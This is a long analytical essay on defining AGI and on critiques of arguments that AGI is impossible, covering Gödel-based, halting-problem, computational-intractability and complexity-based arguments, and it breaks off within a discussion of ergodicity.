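Graded levels are one way to describe progress toward AGI without setting a single threshold for it. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates performance and generality separately, in a table with one column for narrow systems and one for general systems. Level 0 is no AI, and Level 1, "emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a system to match at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Level 5 system outperforms everyone. *Towards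 Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table, in which the Go-playing program AlphaGo is at Level 4 among narrow systems and no general system has reached that level.

The DeepMind authors compare their scheme with the levels of autonomous driving, which let engineers describe how much of the driving a car does without arguing over whether it is "self-driving". Fletcher and Khan likewise prefer to treat AGI as a contested area of research rather than a milestone that a winning company can declare.

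Anyone who grades AI by levels still has to decide what to measure. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines five levels with numerical conditions. To reach the third, a system must keep improving itself for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. A system that stopped changing after training could therefore reach Level 4 in DeepMind's scheme but no higher than the second level in this one.

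A later DeepMind framework gives a system separate scores instead of a single grade. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing systems on private tasks that cover ten mental faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition. For each faculty they would report the share of a human sample that the system outperforms, which shows where it is weak. They say good tests are still scarce for several faculties, including attention and learning. Their sample represents adults who finished secondary school, whereas the 2023 framework compared systems with skilled adults, so the 99th percentile will often be a lower bar than before.

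With a fixed definition of AGI, researchers can at least track progress towards it. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

People who study the dangers of AGI also need the term because they have to discuss systems that don't exist yet. A list of specific applications would leave out the system that worries them most, one that can do nearly everything and act on its own. In his newsletter Import AI (2023), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the DeepMind paper as a possible reference point for policymakers. He linked its highest level of autonomy to concentration of power and to misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

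Needing a name for something is not a reason to aim at it, however. Epidemiologists need the word "pandemic", but they work to prevent pandemics. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that research on how systems behave and what risks they pose proceeds without the label "AGI", so this work doesn't have to wait for a definition. For example, a tester can find out whether a model deceives its users without deciding whether the model is AGI.

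### From disagreement to incoherence

Disagreement over how to define AGI doesn't show that the goal is incoherent. Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species, and conservationists still protect species. Several definitions can each be consistent, and *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that rival definitions of intelligence may answer different questions. Aguilera Briones similarly regards DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks's ten areas and Chollet's skill acquisition as three different quantities, not three estimates of one. If so, their results can differ without contradicting each other, just as measurements of a room's length and area can.

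The inference would hold if every available definition were also faulty on its own. Goldfeder and colleagues come close to claiming this, with a table of seven definitions that each fail one of their three tests. But they mark four as inconsistent only because of the word "general", and a change of name would fix that. One sound definition would defeat the claim, and Hendrycks's is a good candidate, since well-educated adults exist and matching one involves no contradiction.

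The inference would also hold if people who pursue AGI were committed to several definitions at once and nothing could satisfy them all. OpenAI comes closest to this, since its charter defines AGI by whether a system outperforms people and a contract reportedly defines it by profits. A system could meet one definition without the other, but a single system could meet both, so even this combination is coherent.

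If two groups mean different things by AGI, and those meanings call for different research, the shared word can make them look as if they are working together when they aren't, provided neither notices the difference. For example, a laboratory that follows OpenAI's definition might collect records of office work, while one that follows Chollet's might build unfamiliar puzzles.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make roughly this weaker claim. They write in their conference slides that contested ideas become a problem only when people ignore the tensions. In their paper, they cite an argument that disagreement about privacy has helped the concept adapt to new technology.

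## Checking the argument from Gödel's theorem and uncomputability

Some critics claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, even if it is a clear and worthwhile goal. Their best-known argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose both used the theorem to argue that no computer program can match the human mind.

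### What Gödel proved

A *formal system* is a list of starting assumptions, or axioms, with rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are explicit enough for a computer to check whether a proof follows them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers adding and multiplying the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

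For any formal system S that includes this much arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "S has no proof of G". If S had a proof of G, it could also prove that this proof exists, because S can check proofs. That would contradict G, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true. Adding G to the axioms gives a larger system with an unprovable statement of its own.

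Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

The argument in Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine can do all the arithmetic a person can.
2. The machine has a fixed number of kinds of operation and starting assumptions, so someone with enough time and paper could write out its workings as a formal system S.
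3. If S is consistent, there is a statement G that it cannot prove.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. The person can do something the machine can't, so the person is not that machine.
6. The same reasoning applies to any other machine, including one that has G as an extra axiom, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Even if every step were correct, the conclusion would be weaker than "AGI is impossible". Lucas concedes that G is a rather trivial thing to fail at, and he expects machines to imitate any particular piece of mental behaviour. He also allows that engineers might build something so complex that it could answer Gödel's question correctly, though he would then call it a mind and no longer a machine.

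### The missing "if"

Most critics object to the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if S is consistent*, and S can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G itself is true, the person has to know that S is consistent, and Lucas admits that there is "no absolute proof of this".

People have good grounds for believing that some systems are consistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe this of Peano arithmetic, so they accept its G as true. But a program that uses the stronger axioms of set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and therefore prove the same G. The mathematicians have outdone only a program restricted to Peano arithmetic. To outdo a machine that supposedly equals them, they would have to know that everything they are prepared to assert about numbers is consistent.

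Lucas replies that people can reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds, because they must assume it to think at all and they drop contradictions when they find them. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that people may have to assume something false. Around 1900 many mathematicians trusted the principle that every description defines a set, until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it. Anyone who had claimed to "see" that the G of a system built on that principle was true would have been wrong. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own G, which makes G false.

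### Replies from Turing, Putnam and Benacerraf

Turing (1950) had answered an early form of the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He observed that people also get questions wrong, and that anyone who outwits a machine this way has scored a "petty triumph" over that machine alone, since another machine could answer the question. Lucas replied that beating one machine at a time is enough, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must be able to name the machine. He is right that he need not beat every machine at once, but he must be able to beat whichever one is named, and that again requires knowing that the named machine is consistent.

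The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be *inconsistent* machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answered that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people reject contradictions when they notice them. But a contradiction may go unnoticed, and a program need not derive every conclusion that follows from its mistakes. A large language model carries out its calculations exactly, yet it can give contradictory answers in different conversations without going on to output that 0 = 1.

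Psychological evidence supports Putnam's side. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, argues that Gödel's theorem applies to human reasoning only if people never make mistakes and reason only by formal rules. Neither condition holds. In experiments on estimating magnitudes, a third of participants gave answers wrong by roughly 30,000%.

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. A computer can write down G from a program's description, as Charlesworth notes, but it is hard to know that a program as complicated as a human mind is consistent. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him, but they would also have to establish the consistency, and it is unclear how they could.

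Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are problems about whole-number equations that people can never solve. Lucas believes that Gödel thought such problems did not exist, which would leave only the claim about the mind. But the theorem leaves both possibilities open, so ruling out such problems would need a separate argument. Charlesworth argues that even Gödel's either-or conclusion assumes that human reasoning never goes wrong.

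### Penrose's later version

Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) contains an argument close to Lucas's, and faces the same objections. His *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) adds another, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found more interesting and novel, though most commentators had ignored it. In Chalmers's summary, a person reasons like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning.
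2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. F is therefore sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F".
3. I therefore know that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that statement.
5. But on the supposition that I am F, F′ can prove whatever I can work out from that supposition. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

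This version partly avoids Benacerraf's objection, because the person infers that F is sound from knowing that their own reasoning is, and doesn't have to check a hugely complicated program for consistency. Chalmers thinks the claim to know one's own soundness is the weakest part of the argument, and he tries to show that it leads to a contradiction on its own. If he is right, Penrose's contradiction is no reason to give up the supposition that a formal system captures human reasoning.

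Mathematicians sometimes make mistakes that their colleagues accept. The computer scientist Drew McDermott cites Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they regard as "unassailably" true. McDermott finds that term too vague. A mathematician in 1885 would also have struggled to say why Kempe's result was not unassailably true.

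Penrose then concludes that consciousness depends on quantum processes in the brain that no computer can reproduce. If he were right, ordinary computers would lack something brains have, but engineers might still build a device that used the same physics.

### The halting problem

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) looks back on his argument and explains that he could have started from a theorem of Turing's, which is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

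Suppose that a program, H, could always correctly predict whether a given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program P, D uses H to predict whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. If H predicts that P would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H predicts that P would run for ever, D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H's prediction is wrong, so no such program can exist.

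The theorem applies only if the answer must be correct in *every* case. Many cases are easy for both programs and people, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. Others are hard for both. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that this program never stops, and mathematicians have been trying to settle it since 1742.

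Critics of AGI often cite Rice's theorem, a more general form of Turing's result. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems about what AI cannot do, describes it as extending the halting result to other properties of programs. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property. One such property is always giving the answer 0.

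### Does the limit bind people too?

AGI is usually defined by what people can do, so an impossibility argument of this kind works only if people can do the task that machines cannot, with both held to the same standard. If people can't do it either, the limit is real but doesn't separate them from machines. The argument also fails if it requires machines to be right in every case but people to be right only in some.

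The halting problem doesn't currently show that people can do something no program could. Nobody has a method that works for every program, and a program could store the answers to any particular cases people have solved. The philosopher David Boyer made a similar point against Lucas in 1983, noting that any human being produces only a finite amount of output, which a machine could reproduce. Lucas replied that what matters is what a person *could* do. That is a fair distinction, but his argument then depends on a claim about unlimited human potential, which no record of actual human performance could establish.

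The philosopher C. Whiteley likened Lucas's argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" in a 1962 reply, also titled *Minds, Machines and Godel*. He turned the argument against Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but if he doesn't, it may well be true, and other people or a chatbot could say so. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas was less intelligent than his readers or the chatbot.

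### The Infinite Choice Barrier

A recent argument claims to prove that AGI is impossible without relying on Gödel sentences or on Penrose's physics. Max Schlereth announced it online in May 2025 under the name mmschlereth (2025), in *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, as a reason to think AGI "provably impossible". He defines AGI as an algorithmic system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. His main theorem uses four ingredients:

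- X is an "irreducibly infinite" collection of decision problems, meaning that no procedure could list them all.
- Φ(x) is the best answer to a problem x.
- π is a program that gives an answer to every problem in X.
- Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) measures how far the program's answer falls short of the best one.

According to the theorem, for any margin ε greater than zero, there is some problem x on which the program's loss is at least ε. The formula is based on Schlereth's view that in many real decisions, no one can list the options and each new consideration changes what counts as a good answer. A program can only work within its given symbols and rules, whereas Einstein gave up Newton's idea of absolute time and started from a new one.

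The argument is partly right. If no program can compute all the best answers, as with the halting problem, then every program fails on some problems. It must fail on infinitely many, because a programmer could fix a finite number of failures by adding the right answers. Developers therefore can't promise a program that is right about everything. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly think that results of this kind rule out 100% guarantees of security.

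Schlereth's proof sketch does not establish the theorem, though. He notes that Rice's theorem covers the property of "being nearly optimal on every problem in X", and infers that no program has it. But Rice's theorem means only that no program can always *recognise* which programs have the property. By the same reasoning, no program could tell odd numbers from even ones, because Rice's theorem covers that property too, yet such a program is easy to write.

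To repair the proof, Schlereth would have to show that the best answers to real decisions are uncomputable. In one of his examples, according to a summary by mita, in *AGI is Impossible [Paper Summary]*, a wife asks her husband whether she has gained weight. An AI weighs honesty against kindness, then the history of the marriage, then her tone of voice, and never finishes. This doesn't fit the theorem, which assumes a program that always gives an answer. It doesn't describe real systems either, since chatbots answer such questions in seconds and a programmer can always set a time limit. The question also probably has no single best answer, and without one the loss has no definite value.

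The theorem also doesn't show that a program can't match people, which is how Schlereth defines AGI, because a program can match people without being optimal. When Schlereth, posting on the forum Hacker News as ICBTheory, presented a third paper in *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* in July 2025, one commenter objected that AGI does not require the best solution to every problem. Another pointed out that people have not shown that they can make near-optimal decisions on infinitely many tasks either.

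In an earlier discussion, *AGI is Mathematically Impossible 2*, a reader asked why the proof did not apply to humans. Schlereth, writing as ICBTheory, conceded that "human rationality is equally limited as algorithms" and that neither could reason its way from Newton to Einstein. He added that physical laws allow more than algorithmic thinking, and that people do innovate. His case against AGI therefore depends on the claim that people innovate by some non-algorithmic means, which the theorem doesn't support. Whether a computer could in principle simulate the physical processes in a brain is a separate dispute.

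The example of Einstein also doesn't match the theorem. The theorem shows that each program gets some problem wrong, but the problem may differ from program to program. To show that no program could have discovered relativity, one would need a single problem that every program gets wrong. For any single question with an answer that someone can write down, a trivial program prints the right answer. Schlereth also argues that a system with a fixed set of symbols cannot form new concepts, but such a system still allows new combinations and definitions. Physicists wrote the theory of relativity in existing alphabets and gave new meanings to old words such as "simultaneous".

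His other arguments come from information theory and the theory of complexity. Schlereth (2025) claims that entropy, a measure of uncertainty, becomes infinite when extreme outcomes are common enough, a condition he writes as α ≤ 1. On the standard reading, this means that the chance of an outcome greater than x shrinks no faster than 1/x. The average outcome is then infinite, but the entropy can still be finite. For example, if outcomes start at 1 and the chance of exceeding x is exactly 1/x, the entropy is 2 in natural units and the median outcome is 2. A learner could estimate that median from data, and people have to cope with the same extremes.

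In his third paper, Schlereth argues that many real-world problems, especially those involving social meaning, have no description shorter than themselves, so no program can learn them. Such problems exist, like the random tables in LeCun's count. But a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which Schlereth cites, makes it difficult to prove that any particular problem is one of them. As Brcic and Yampolskiy explain, a formal system can't prove how complex a string of symbols is once that complexity passes a certain limit. People do learn to handle social situations tolerably well from limited experience, which suggests that those situations contain patterns.

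In May 2026 Schlereth listed a version of the argument that he says has been verified with Coq, software that checks proofs line by line. Coq can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions it is given, but not that real decisions meet those assumptions or that people escape the limit.

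## Checking the proof that human-like behaviour cannot be learned from data

Penrose and Schlereth argue that no program could match the human mind. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij grants that AGI may be possible in principle. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), she, Guest and four other colleagues assume that a program that behaves like a person exists, but claim to prove that nobody could find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. Their abstract calls the creation of human-like or human-level cognition "intrinsically computationally intractable".

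### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI by training it on records of human behaviour. Her job is much easier than a real engineer's because her records contain no errors or irrelevant details, and she can use any learning method at no cost, including methods nobody has invented yet. The proof also assumes, in her favour, that human thinking is a form of computation, so at least one suitable program exists. According to the paper, if the task is infeasible even under these conditions, it must be infeasible for real engineers too.

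Each record pairs a situation with something a person did in it, and the authors write both as strings of 0s and 1s. They call the task AI-by-Learning. Given a size limit K and a way to draw records from a distribution D, Ingenia has to find a program, at most K long, for an algorithm A. With probability at least δ(n), the algorithm she finds must satisfy:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn from D

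- D is the distribution: which situations and behaviours occur, and how often.
- s is a situation, and n is the maximum length of its description.
- A(s) is what the algorithm does in situation s.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and |B| is how many there are.
- B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s, and |B_s| is how many there are.
- |B_s|/|B| is therefore the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random.
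- ε(n) (epsilon) is the margin by which the algorithm must beat chance.
- δ(n) (delta) is how often Ingenia's method must succeed in finding such an algorithm.

Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, because they only have to be *non-negligible*, which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. With d = 2 and situations 1,000 digits long, each can be as small as one in a million. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, an AI that is right 50.0001% of the time is good enough, and Ingenia's method needs to produce such an AI only once in a million attempts.

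### Intractable problems and reductions

Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. If n is 100, an algorithm that needs n² steps takes 10,000, while one that needs 2^n steps takes about 10^30. Rich, de Haan and colleagues, including van Rooij, point out in an earlier paper, *How hard is cognitive science?* (2021), that this is more than the number of seconds since the universe began. At a billion steps per second, the calculation would take about 40 trillion years.

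The proof shows that AI-by-Learning is *NP-hard*. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as fitting a school timetable to a list of requirements. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the conclusion that AI-by-Learning is intractable depends on that assumption.

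Researchers usually show that a problem is hard by *reduction*, which means showing that anyone who could solve it could also solve a problem already known to be hard. For example, someone with a machine that can only square numbers can use it to multiply, because x × y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. To multiply 7 by 5, they square 12 and 2 to get 144 and 4, then divide the difference by 4 to get 35. The other steps are easy, so if multiplying is hard, squaring must be hard too.

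### How the proof works

Van Rooij's team starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver can draw samples, each consisting of a string x of n digits and a label y that is 0 or 1. The solver also gets a size limit k and a promise that one of these statements is true:

- *Perfect*: some fast program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
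- *Chance*: no program of size at most k, fast or slow, is right more than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c) of the time, where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The solver has to say which statement is true. If c is 1/2 and n is 100, the limit in the chance case is about 50.1%, and it gets closer to 50% very quickly as n grows. Telling the two cases apart is hard because there are far too many programs to try one by one, and Hirahara's result implies that no shortcut works in every case.

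The proof then turns a learner for AI-by-Learning into a solver for Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give M its samples, treating each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour, with K equal to k.
3. Run M many times, since it may rarely succeed. If it succeeds once in 100 runs on average, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000.
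4. Test each resulting algorithm on fresh samples and keep the most accurate one.
5. If that algorithm is right noticeably more than half the time, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, M must eventually find a program that does better than chance, so the answer is correct. If no program of that size can do better than chance, nothing M produces can pass the test, so the answer is again correct. M would therefore solve a problem that has no fast solution, so M cannot exist.

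The argument depends on its tight size limit. In the chance case, a program slightly longer than k might still predict every label, so the argument doesn't cover an engineer who accepts a longer program than necessary. This gap can probably be fixed, because hardness results based on cryptography don't depend on such a tight limit.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Step 2 has a more serious problem. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D means the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but any distribution that a fast program can sample from in the proof. A method could therefore learn well from human records but fail on the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case steps 3 to 5 would not work.

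The squaring machine illustrates the same mistake. A machine that only has to square powers of ten is easy to build, since it just doubles the number of zeros, but nobody could use it to multiply 7 by 5. The difficulty of multiplying therefore doesn't show that this machine is hard to build.

The appendix to the original paper requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work with that requirement, but then it concerns learning in general. Human behaviour has a very unusual distribution. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they react to have the regular structure of natural images. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about a huge range of possible problems need not apply to the ones that occur.

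Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. Apart from the names, nothing in it refers to people, so "photograph" and "label" could replace "situation" and "behaviour". It would then prove that no method can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, but a neural network did so in 2012. One could reply that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas intractability concerns how difficulty grows with size. This reply does not apply to his simpler example, which is sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. This is easy to learn for images of any size, yet the same reasoning would make it intractable.

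He compares the mistake to a well-known one about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable satisfies a logical formula. SAT is NP-hard, but many formulas are easy. If every condition has the form "A or B", then making A false forces B to be true, and a computer can quickly follow these implications to check for a contradiction. Showing that a particular kind of formula is hard therefore requires examining that kind. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about proteins. Predicting how an arbitrary protein chain folds is NP-hard, but the proteins found in nature are a small and regular selection, and AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many of them from data.

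Another problem is that van Rooij and colleagues set a low pass mark for Ingenia. Suppose the situations are typed questions and the behaviours are strings of text. If people might give 1,000 different replies to a question, out of a billion possible strings, a random string has a one-in-a-million chance of being human-like. A program that always replies "I don't know" does far better, because people might well give that reply to at least one question in a hundred. It therefore meets the formal standard for human behaviour without learning anything. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that the AI systems that engineers build fail even this standard, which can't be right for typed questions. They could raise the standard, but they would then need to prove that human data is hard to learn from to that higher standard.

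### The authors' answers

Guerzhoy reads the paper, and a post that van Rooij wrote on X in August 2023, when the work was still a preprint, as implying an answer, which is that the proof allows only distributions that a fast program can sample. This deals with the complaint that the theorem is about distributions no realistic process could produce. It doesn't connect the theorem to people, because a fast program can also sample gibberish, or the output of a *cryptographic hash function*, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that no known method can feasibly reverse it.

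In 2024, Neerlandistiek, a Dutch website on language and literature, reported on one of van Rooij's talks. The report states that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification makes the statement more accurate than the abstract, but it leaves open the disputed question of whether reasonable assumptions about human cognition would make the problem tractable.

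In the published paper, van Rooij and colleagues also respond to people who are impressed by current AI. They expect systems to look human-like in undemanding tests and fail rigorous ones, and they cite studies of language and speech recognition in which this happened. Those studies are evidence about the systems tested, but they only weakly support the theorem, since poor training data or design could also explain why a system differs from people. If van Rooij and colleagues also treat every apparent success as a sign of poor testing, no result could count against their claim.

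They also reply that engineers couldn't get around the theorem by building a mind in parts. If engineers could efficiently learn models of language, perception and reasoning, and efficiently combine them, they would have an efficient way to model all of cognition, which the theorem rules out. This follows only if the theorem applies to human cognition, so it doesn't answer Guerzhoy either.

### What a repaired proof would have to show

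Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of some property it certainly has. It would also require showing that a fast program can turn every instance of a known hard problem into records of what people do in real situations. A learner that succeeded only on human behaviour would then still solve the hard problem.

One possible way to prove that human-like behaviour cannot be learned from data starts from the fact that people can follow algorithms, including ones whose results are hard to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. They can do more with pen and paper, but complete records of their behaviour would then include the intermediate steps, which make the algorithm easier to learn. If the records left out a secret key that someone used to encrypt a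 message, no learner could predict the result. Another person couldn't predict it either, so failing to do so would not make an AI less human-like.

A repaired proof would also have to cover learners designed for human data. Convolutional neural networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, learn from photographs far more easily than a method with no built-in assumptions. Nobody has proved whether suitable assumptions exist for human behaviour.

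The time a method takes also depends on the size of the situation. A method that takes 2^(n/1,000) steps on an input of size n is intractable by the formal definition, but for n = 10,000 it needs only 1,024 steps. NP-hardness alone therefore doesn't support the claim that situations of human complexity would take an astronomical amount of time. Supporting it would require an estimate for situations of that size.

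The existence of people is a problem for the broadest version of the claim, that creating human-level cognition by any means is intractable. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if this were true, either fast methods for NP problems exist or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Another possibility, closer to his own point about SAT, is that producing human minds is an easy case of a hard general problem. But evolution did not learn from records of human behaviour, so its success doesn't refute the narrower claim about Ingenia.

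Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply to imitating people rather than to doing their tasks well. A chess program can learn by playing against itself, without records of human games, and beat every human player with moves that no person would consider. A system that did all intellectual work in this way would be AGI in the usual sense, whether or not it behaved like a person.

### What the theorem establishes

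If the usual assumptions about NP hold, no fast method can learn from every distribution that a fast program can sample, even when the data is perfect and a short, fast program fits it exactly. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some easily computed functions are not learnable. The paper that presents the proof applies this result to an argument that AGI enthusiasts sometimes make, that human thinking is computation and so enough data and computing power must eventually reproduce it. The theorem shows that this does not follow, because a program can exist even when there is no feasible way to find it from examples.

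Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody can call AGI inevitable without having a tractable procedure for producing it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But forecasting that people will probably build it doesn't require a procedure that always works, just as forecasting that doctors will cure a disease doesn't require a guaranteed method of finding drugs. Van Rooij and colleagues also limit their prediction to "the next few decades or so", so they do not claim here that AGI will always remain hypothetical.

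Earlier work by Rich and colleagues suggests a more careful reading of the theorem. They imagined a scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who tries to infer the mental process behind a set of observed behaviours, and proved that no fast method can do this for every data set. If the length of the explanation is unlimited, no algorithm can do it, however slow. They concluded that cognitive scientists should not look for a fixed, general procedure for generating good explanations, but they didn't conclude that cognitive science would fail. By the same reasoning, Ingenia has no procedure guaranteed to work on every data set, which leaves open whether she can succeed with data about people.

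### AI as a tool for studying the mind

The paper proposes another use for AI: helping cognitive scientists reason about how minds might work. It rejects *makeism*, the belief that people can build cognition in a computer and that building it is enough to explain it. Some makeists also believe that cognition can't be explained without building it. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1957 that machines could already think and learn, and that they would soon handle the same range of problems as the human mind. But he also described AI as a way to find out how people work, and the paper aims to revive that use.

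On this view, the claim that thinking is computation is useful even if nobody ever builds a thinking machine. Without building one, researchers can describe a mental ability as a problem to solve and ask whether any brain could solve the problem as described. For example, a theory might hold that travellers pack by comparing every possible selection from 40 items. There are about a trillion selections, too many for a brain to compare, so the theory must be wrong as it stands. A researcher might propose instead that people decide on clothes, books and medicines separately.

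Computer simulations are also useful as thought experiments that show what would follow if a theory were true. For instance, researchers can damage a simulated network to see which abilities it loses. The authors warn against treating the simulation as the thing itself, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Someone who sees only a sorted list cannot tell which sorting method produced it, or whether a person or a computer did the sorting. Similarly, a chatbot may answer questions as people do but arrive at its answers differently.

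This last argument doesn't depend on the Ingenia theorem. Even a perfect imitation of a person could leave cognitive scientists without an explanation of how people think. A news article from Radboud University on the work of van Rooij and her co-author Olivia Guest compares AI models with tide tables, which people used to predict tides long before they knew what caused them. The comparison supports their point about explanation, but a captain can still use a tide table to decide when to sail. A system that reproduced human behaviour without explaining it might likewise do much of people's intellectual work.

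## Checking the argument that the mind is too complex to model

Van Rooij and her colleagues assume that a program with human-like behaviour exists, but deny that anyone could find it in a realistic time. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded the German AI company Cognotekt, and the philosopher Barry Smith doubt that people could ever describe the mind well enough in mathematics for a program to match it. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) still conclude, as they did in the 2022 first edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is impossible "for mathematical reasons".

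### The argument in outline

In their October 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith start from the premise that intelligence comes from a complex system, which mathematics can describe only in part. Because computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no program can reproduce intelligent behaviour.

"Complex" does not just mean complicated here. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with *logic systems*, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. The weather and the stock market are typical complex systems. Simon (2023), a philosopher at the University of Montreal who reviewed the first edition, lists the seven features that the book attributes to them:

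- Their parts and boundaries change over time.
- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways and can take on new roles.
- All four basic physical forces act in them together.
- They are non-ergodic, a term from the mathematics of averages.
- A supply of energy keeps them from settling into a steady state.
- What belongs to the system and what belongs to its surroundings keeps shifting.
- They are chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can become a large one later.

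This complexity might be a problem for AI in two ways. An AI would have to act in a complex world, and engineers who wanted to emulate a brain would have to copy a complex system. Simon treats these as separate arguments.

### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

Landgrebe and Smith regard ergodicity as the clearest formal way to explain why learning from the past may fail to predict the future. London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* defines ergodicity by whether the expected value is the same as the time average. The expected value is an average over everything that might happen at one moment, and the time average is taken over a single long history. A process is *ergodic* with respect to some quantity if the two are equal. For example, one person who rolls a die 6,000 times will average close to 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who each roll a die once.

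Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a *non-ergodic* process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has multiplied their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round. If every player starts with $100, the two averages soon move far apart:

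| Rounds | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of a player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players have more than they started with. The average is high because of a few extremely lucky players, so it is a very poor guide to any one player's result.

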